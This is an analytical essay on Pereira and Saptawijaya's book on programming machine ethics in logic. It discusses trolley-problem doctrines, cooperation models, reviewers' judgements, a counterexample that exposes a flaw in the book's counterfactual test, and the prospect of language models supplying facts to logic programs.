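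Intention recognition comes closest to a working link between the book's two halves, because the authors had also used EPA, the system behind the jury example, to recognise intentions. But "intention" means something different in each half. In the trolley cases, the question is whether the agent uses a death as a means to an end. In the games, it is whether the partner will cooperate next, which an agent could predict very well without any concept of a means.

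Pereira and Saptawijaya also look for a link in human evolution, but the evidence they cite supports two different explanations. They adopt Nicolas Baumard's hypothesis that morality arose because people needed to attract partners for mutual help, rather than because they found new ways to punish free-riders. They then draw at length on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who holds that conscience evolved because groups punished bullies and cheats. The two accounts may be compatible, but the chapter doesn't explain how, and the simulations were not designed to test one against the other.

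### Pereira's later work

Pereira has since concentrated on morality in groups. With Han and others, he extended the work on commitments to public goods games, in which members of a group decide whether to contribute to something that benefits all of them. When some members refuse to commit, the others can either abandon the project or give up some of their own payoff to restrict how much those members benefit. Restriction often works better, especially in large groups. Pereira's 2020 book with António Lopes, *Machine Ethics*, covers the non-technical issues.

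Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, review this research and add guilt and counterfactual reasoning to the abilities that help cooperation. They now prefer the bottom-up approach and warn that applying established moral theories, such as Kant's, may make injustices worse. They also write that "consensus is not a reliable criterion" of what is right. These views are a considerable change from the trolley programs, which relied on established doctrines and majority opinion. The review still presents separate methods for individuals and groups, and the two remain largely unconnected.

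### Is cooperation the same as morality?

All of these results are about cooperation, and connecting them to morality takes a further argument. The prisoners in the dilemma cooperate by keeping quiet, which isn't necessarily moral if they are guilty. Commitment isn't necessarily moral either. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, the ability to commit can help everyone in some games, but in others it only helps one player take a larger share, and even commitments that harm the common good can evolve. Han and colleagues found that commitment promotes cooperation in a game where cooperation is good for both players, but this doesn't show that commitment is a moral ability in general.

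Philosophers have a more basic objection, which Veit tries to answer in *Modeling Morality*. J. McKenzie Alexander, who builds such models himself, distinguishes between conforming to morality "thinly" and "thickly". Someone who gives to the poor only to improve their reputation conforms thinly. To conform thickly, a person also needs enough of the right beliefs, intentions and desires. A simulation tracks which strategies spread, and any strategy can be read as mere behaviour, even if the programmer has named it "apologise". Veit replies that the models still explain a good deal, because they show how moral behaviour could have arisen and survived among cheats. This is a reasonable defence of the models as a partial explanation, but that explanation leaves out moral judgement.

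A more recent reply tries to bring morality back in through the emotions. It assumes that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as guilt and anger, and treats an emotion as a mechanism that responds to certain events by pushing a person towards certain acts. A program can represent such a mechanism. In a simple demonstration, only some agents have anger. Being cheated lowers their payoff further and may lead them to punish the cheat, but they can still defect. How moral the population is then depends on how widespread the mechanism is, and two agents can make the same move when only one of them is moral.

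If what matters about an emotion is what it makes people do, this answers the claim that no such model could ever represent moral motivation. It does less to defend the models behind the book. Han and Pereira describe their work as "sans emotions", and an apology in it is a transfer of points that a fixed strategy triggers after a mistake. Pereira's later models of guilt are better candidates for representing moral motivation. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a separate study of guilt and apology, credits him and his colleagues with connecting the apology models to the evolution of guilt.

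## How did reviewers judge the book, and do the critics' objections hold?

### Two favourable reviews

Springer's page for *Programming Machine Ethics* carries favourable quotations from two reviews. One is by Sean Welsh, of the philosophy department at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and the other is by Robert Kowalski, a co-founder of logic programming, whose earlier support Pereira and Saptawijaya had cited.

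In his *Minds and Machines* review, *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics*, Welsh (2016) compares the first machine ethicists to explorers who landed on a beach and argued about how to get through the jungle. He writes that the book "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market" and recommends it to anyone interested in stating moral problems formally enough for robots to solve them. He notes that the book is mostly about programming moral rules into machines, rather than deciding what those rules should be. He does not present this as a complaint, but it leads directly to one of the main objections to the book.

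Kowalski reviewed the book in *AI & Society* in March 2017. In the passage Springer quotes, he praises the range of philosophy, psychology and AI research behind the book, and the "well-crafted computer implementations" that apply it. He also says the book meets an important need as computers enter every part of people's lives.

Kowalski is well qualified to judge the programming but is not a detached observer. He co-wrote the 1993 paper on abductive logic programming that Saptawijaya and Pereira cite for their framework, and Pereira had reviewed Kowalski's 2011 book in *Book review* (2012). Publishers also choose quotations to sell books, so Springer's selection is a poor guide to any reservations the reviewers had. Neither quotation addresses whether the trolley programs get the ethics right.

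### The book's place in later surveys

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They excluded complete books, so the 2016 book was not eligible. They did include Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 paper on ACORDA, and classed the system as one of six that combine duties with outcomes and give priority to duties. They also included the 2012 paper with the jury example, but could not assign it to any one type of ethical theory.

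Tolmeijer and colleagues list the evaluation method for both papers as "face validity", meaning the authors report that a few examples came out as expected. They comment that it is often unclear what this means or how desirable the results are. The criticism is fair for the trolley programs, which Pereira and Saptawijaya tested on a handful of well-known cases with verdicts already in the literature. But it also applies to much of the field, since over half of the surveyed work was evaluated informally or not at all.

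Zhong and colleagues (2025) list three of Pereira's papers with various co-authors, from 2007 to 2012, among the top-down, logic-based approaches, and describe the agents in them as looking ahead to the consequences of hypothetical choices. Their examples of work on double effect come from two other groups. One example is a 2017 system by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote the foreword to *Programming Machine Ethics*. Its logic has explicit operators for beliefs, desires and intentions, so it can represent what an agent intends, whereas QUALM has to infer this from what causes what. Both surveys therefore treat Pereira and Saptawijaya's work as an early example of a broad approach, not as the standard method.

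### Who chooses the doctrine?

Someone building a hospital robot needs to know which moral rules to give it. The book explains how to program both double effect and triple effect but, as Welsh's remark implies, doesn't help the builder choose between them. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that they are not defending either doctrine.

Their neutrality has advantages. A researcher can run two doctrines on the same case and find the exact fact on which they differ, and a philosopher who rejects both can still use the program. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that slightly under 10% of the proposals they surveyed also let the user choose which of several types of ethical theory to implement.

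But the book is less neutral than it looks. ACORDA rules out intentional killings before it counts deaths, and a utilitarian would object to that however the programmer defined "intentional". Pereira and Saptawijaya also test whether a decision is appropriate by whether it agrees with the majority, which is a controversial standard.

Tolmeijer and colleagues give two reasons to distrust popular opinion as a benchmark. Moral views differ between cultures, and a single country can be split on a question such as abortion. A majority can also be badly wrong, as when most people in many places accepted slavery. Using experts or the law instead only partly solves the problem, because ethicists disagree and most everyday lies are legal.

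A review of *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, contrasts their reading of the trolley cases with Pereira and Saptawijaya's. Wallach and Allen see evidence that people's moral responses are complex, while Pereira and Saptawijaya see widely shared judgements that a program can aim to reproduce. The survey by Hauser and colleagues supports Pereira and Saptawijaya on Footbridge, where most people agreed, but it supports Wallach and Allen on Loop, where opinion was almost evenly split.

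A program that matches the majority's judgements may be a good model of how people judge certain cases, which is useful to psychologists. Showing that those judgements are correct requires a further argument, and Pereira later rejected consensus as a reliable criterion.

Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid the problem by restricting machines to the many ordinary settings where experts and the public largely agree on how to behave. This might work for a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. But it would make the book's main examples, trolley dilemmas, less relevant, because designers would try to avoid such cases. The objection therefore holds against using the book as a guide to what a machine should do, but it doesn't refute Pereira and Saptawijaya's narrower claim that logic programming can express the doctrines.

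### A second man on the loop

Critics of logic-based systems often call them brittle, meaning that they can give wrong answers, or none, when a case differs slightly from those their rules were written for. The Loop program has this problem, as one can check by hand from the rules that Saptawijaya and Pereira print. Suppose the air is clear, so the agent knows that the track loops, and two heavy men are standing on it. Only the facts about the men need to change:

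```
on_sidetrack(man1).   heavy_enough(man1).
on_sidetrack(man2).   heavy_enough(man2).

hit(X,Y) ← run_sidetrack(X), on_sidetrack(Y).                % as printed
save_from(X) ← sidetrack(loop), hit(X,Y), heavy_enough(Y).   % as printed
```

If the agent diverts the trolley, the program derives that it hits both men. The counterfactual for the first man is "if the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died." The test blocks hit(trolley, man1) and leaves hit(trolley, man2) in place. The second man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, so the five survive and the counterfactual is not valid. The first man's death therefore counts as a side effect. The second man's death does too, because the first man alone would have stopped the trolley.

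The program's test for double effect forbids the agent to divert the trolley when only one man is on the loop, but permits it when there is a second victim. Yet in both cases the five survive only because the trolley hits people on the loop.

The program unrealistically lets the trolley hit both men when either could have stopped it, but a more realistic version has the same flaw. Suppose the trolley stops at the first man and would reach the second only if it missed the first. The five would still survive without the first collision, so the test would again classify the first man's death as a side effect. The version with two collisions is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, and the version with a backup is a case of preemption. Both are problems for any theory that defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. The test would fail in any programming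 language, so the fault is in the test and not in logic programming.

The repair is to ask what would have happened if the trolley had hit nobody, which means the program has to block both collisions at once. Neither man can then stop the trolley, the five die, and double effect forbids the act. The repaired test still permits Hank to throw the switch in Bystander, because there the five are safe whether or not the trolley hits anyone. Adding a conclusion such as "someone was hit" and blocking only that isn't enough, because the rule for saving the five depends on the individual collisions.

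Even the repaired test fails in some cases. Suppose that in Footbridge, an automatic brake further down the track would stop the trolley before it reached the five. Ian doesn't know about the brake and shoves the man to stop the trolley. If the program includes the brake, it derives that the five would have survived without the collision, so the test classifies the man's death as a side effect, even though Ian used him as a means. Saptawijaya and Pereira could reply that they evaluate counterfactuals from the agent's point of view, so the brake should be left out. If Ian did know about the brake, a preference for fewer deaths would favor doing nothing, but the double effect test alone would still permit the shove.

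*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) defends logic programming on the grounds that its rules are easy to understand and that it can model causes. The paper argues that people need explanations of a machine's decisions before they can justifiably trust it, even if someone has verified its behaviour. The case of the second man on the loop partly supports this argument. A reader can trace the bad verdict to one step in the test and correct it, which would be much harder with a neural network. But someone has to think of the awkward case first, and a reader could easily miss the problem in a program with thousands of rules.

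Tolmeijer and colleagues raise the related difficulty that strict rules need amending for every exception and can become extremely long. Logic programming makes exceptions easier to add, but it doesn't help anyone foresee them.

### Running out of time

A program with good rules might still take too long to apply them. Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down ethical theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Stenseke (2024) examines the problem more systematically in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Stenseke analyses problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds that most lead to difficulties of this kind, which arise from the number of possible combinations, from uncertainty or from the strategies of other agents.

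The trolley cases offer too few options to show the difficulty. An agent with ten independent yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible plans, and one with thirty has more than a billion. As the number of choices grew, a program that compared the consequences of every plan would soon take too long.

Pereira and Saptawijaya use goal-directed search and tabling, which can make many cases much faster to solve but don't guarantee a quick answer in the hardest ones.

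Still, this is a weak reason to prefer a different kind of moral machine, because Stenseke finds difficulties in every category he analyses, including probabilistic and learning methods as well as logic. He describes a trade-off between finding the best answer and finding one efficiently, and argues that complexity should inform the study of human morality too. Any agent will probably need shortcuts, such as the book's stored decisions.

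### From toy dilemmas to real machines

Saptawijaya and Pereira modelled each trolley case separately in ACORDA, so Loop needs its own program even if the one for Footbridge gives the right answer. QUALM's counterfactual test can be reused across cases, but a programmer still has to write down who is on the track, what the trolley will hit and what can stop it. In a real emergency, working out those facts could be most of the task.

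The philosopher Travis LaCroix criticises the use of such cases in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). He argues that researchers misapply philosophical thought experiments by using them to validate a machine's decisions, and his main example is self-driving cars. Philosophers use dilemmas to draw out intuitions and test principles against them, and they often disagree about the answer, but a benchmark needs an answer to treat as correct. He accepts that dilemmas have other, legitimate uses in machine ethics.

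Pereira and Saptawijaya use moral dilemmas both to compare principles and to evaluate their program. Loop is a good case for showing where double and triple effect differ, and using it this way doesn't require agreement about which is right. But when they judge ACORDA by whether it agrees with most people, they treat the majority's survey answers as correct, and LaCroix's criticism applies.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins question the whole project of giving machines moral reasoning. They find the usual reasons for it inadequate, including preventing harm, earning public trust and understanding human morality better. They argue that commercial development of such machines should stop until machine ethicists provide good reasons.

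Their challenge is strongest against the aim of preventing harm. A trolley that brakes whenever its sensors detect something on the track would save many lives without any doctrine of double effect. But ordinary safety engineering doesn't remove every moral choice, because sometimes every available action will harm someone. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too. Engineers may be able to make such choices in advance, and the machine could then follow a rule without being able to reason about it. The aim of understanding morality better is easier to defend, at least for a research program, because it doesn't require anyone to deploy a moral machine.

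Saptawijaya and Pereira reply that their programs are a "proof of concept", and they acknowledge that they used ready-made examples and covered only a few moral issues. This is a reasonable answer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want to halt commercial products, not laboratory prototypes, and to anyone who complains that runaway trolleys are rare. But the programs show only that logic programming can apply a doctrine once a person has described the situation in suitable terms. Whether a machine could produce that description itself remains open. This gap is common in machine ethics, where only 27% of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed processed their input automatically.

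### Could a language model supply the facts?

Zhong and colleagues say a major obstacle for logic-based approaches is that people must encode all relevant information by hand. An obvious way around this is to use a language model to turn ordinary descriptions into facts and rules that a logic program can use.

Xin Quan, Marco Valentino and colleagues tried a combination of this kind in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024). In their system, Logic-Explainer, a language model explains why a described action is morally wrong. A solver then works backwards from the conclusion and tries to prove it from the explanation. If the proof is incomplete, the language model proposes missing premises and the solver tries again. Quan and colleagues found that this produced better explanations than prompting the language model alone. The procedure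 resembles the book's use of abduction, except that the assumptions come from a language model instead of a programmer's list.

A model can supply general knowledge in this way, such as the fact that a heavy object may stop a trolley, but it can't reliably supply facts about a particular scene unless they appear in the description or sensor data. If the description leaves out a man on the side track, the logic program will probably still treat the track as empty. The solver checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, so it can validly derive a bad verdict from a false premise.

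The combination still has an advantage over asking a language model for a verdict directly, because a person can check and correct the facts before the program applies its rules. But accurate facts would not fix a faulty moral test. Even if the language model's output correctly described two heavy men standing on the loop, the original counterfactual test would still classify both deaths as side effects.
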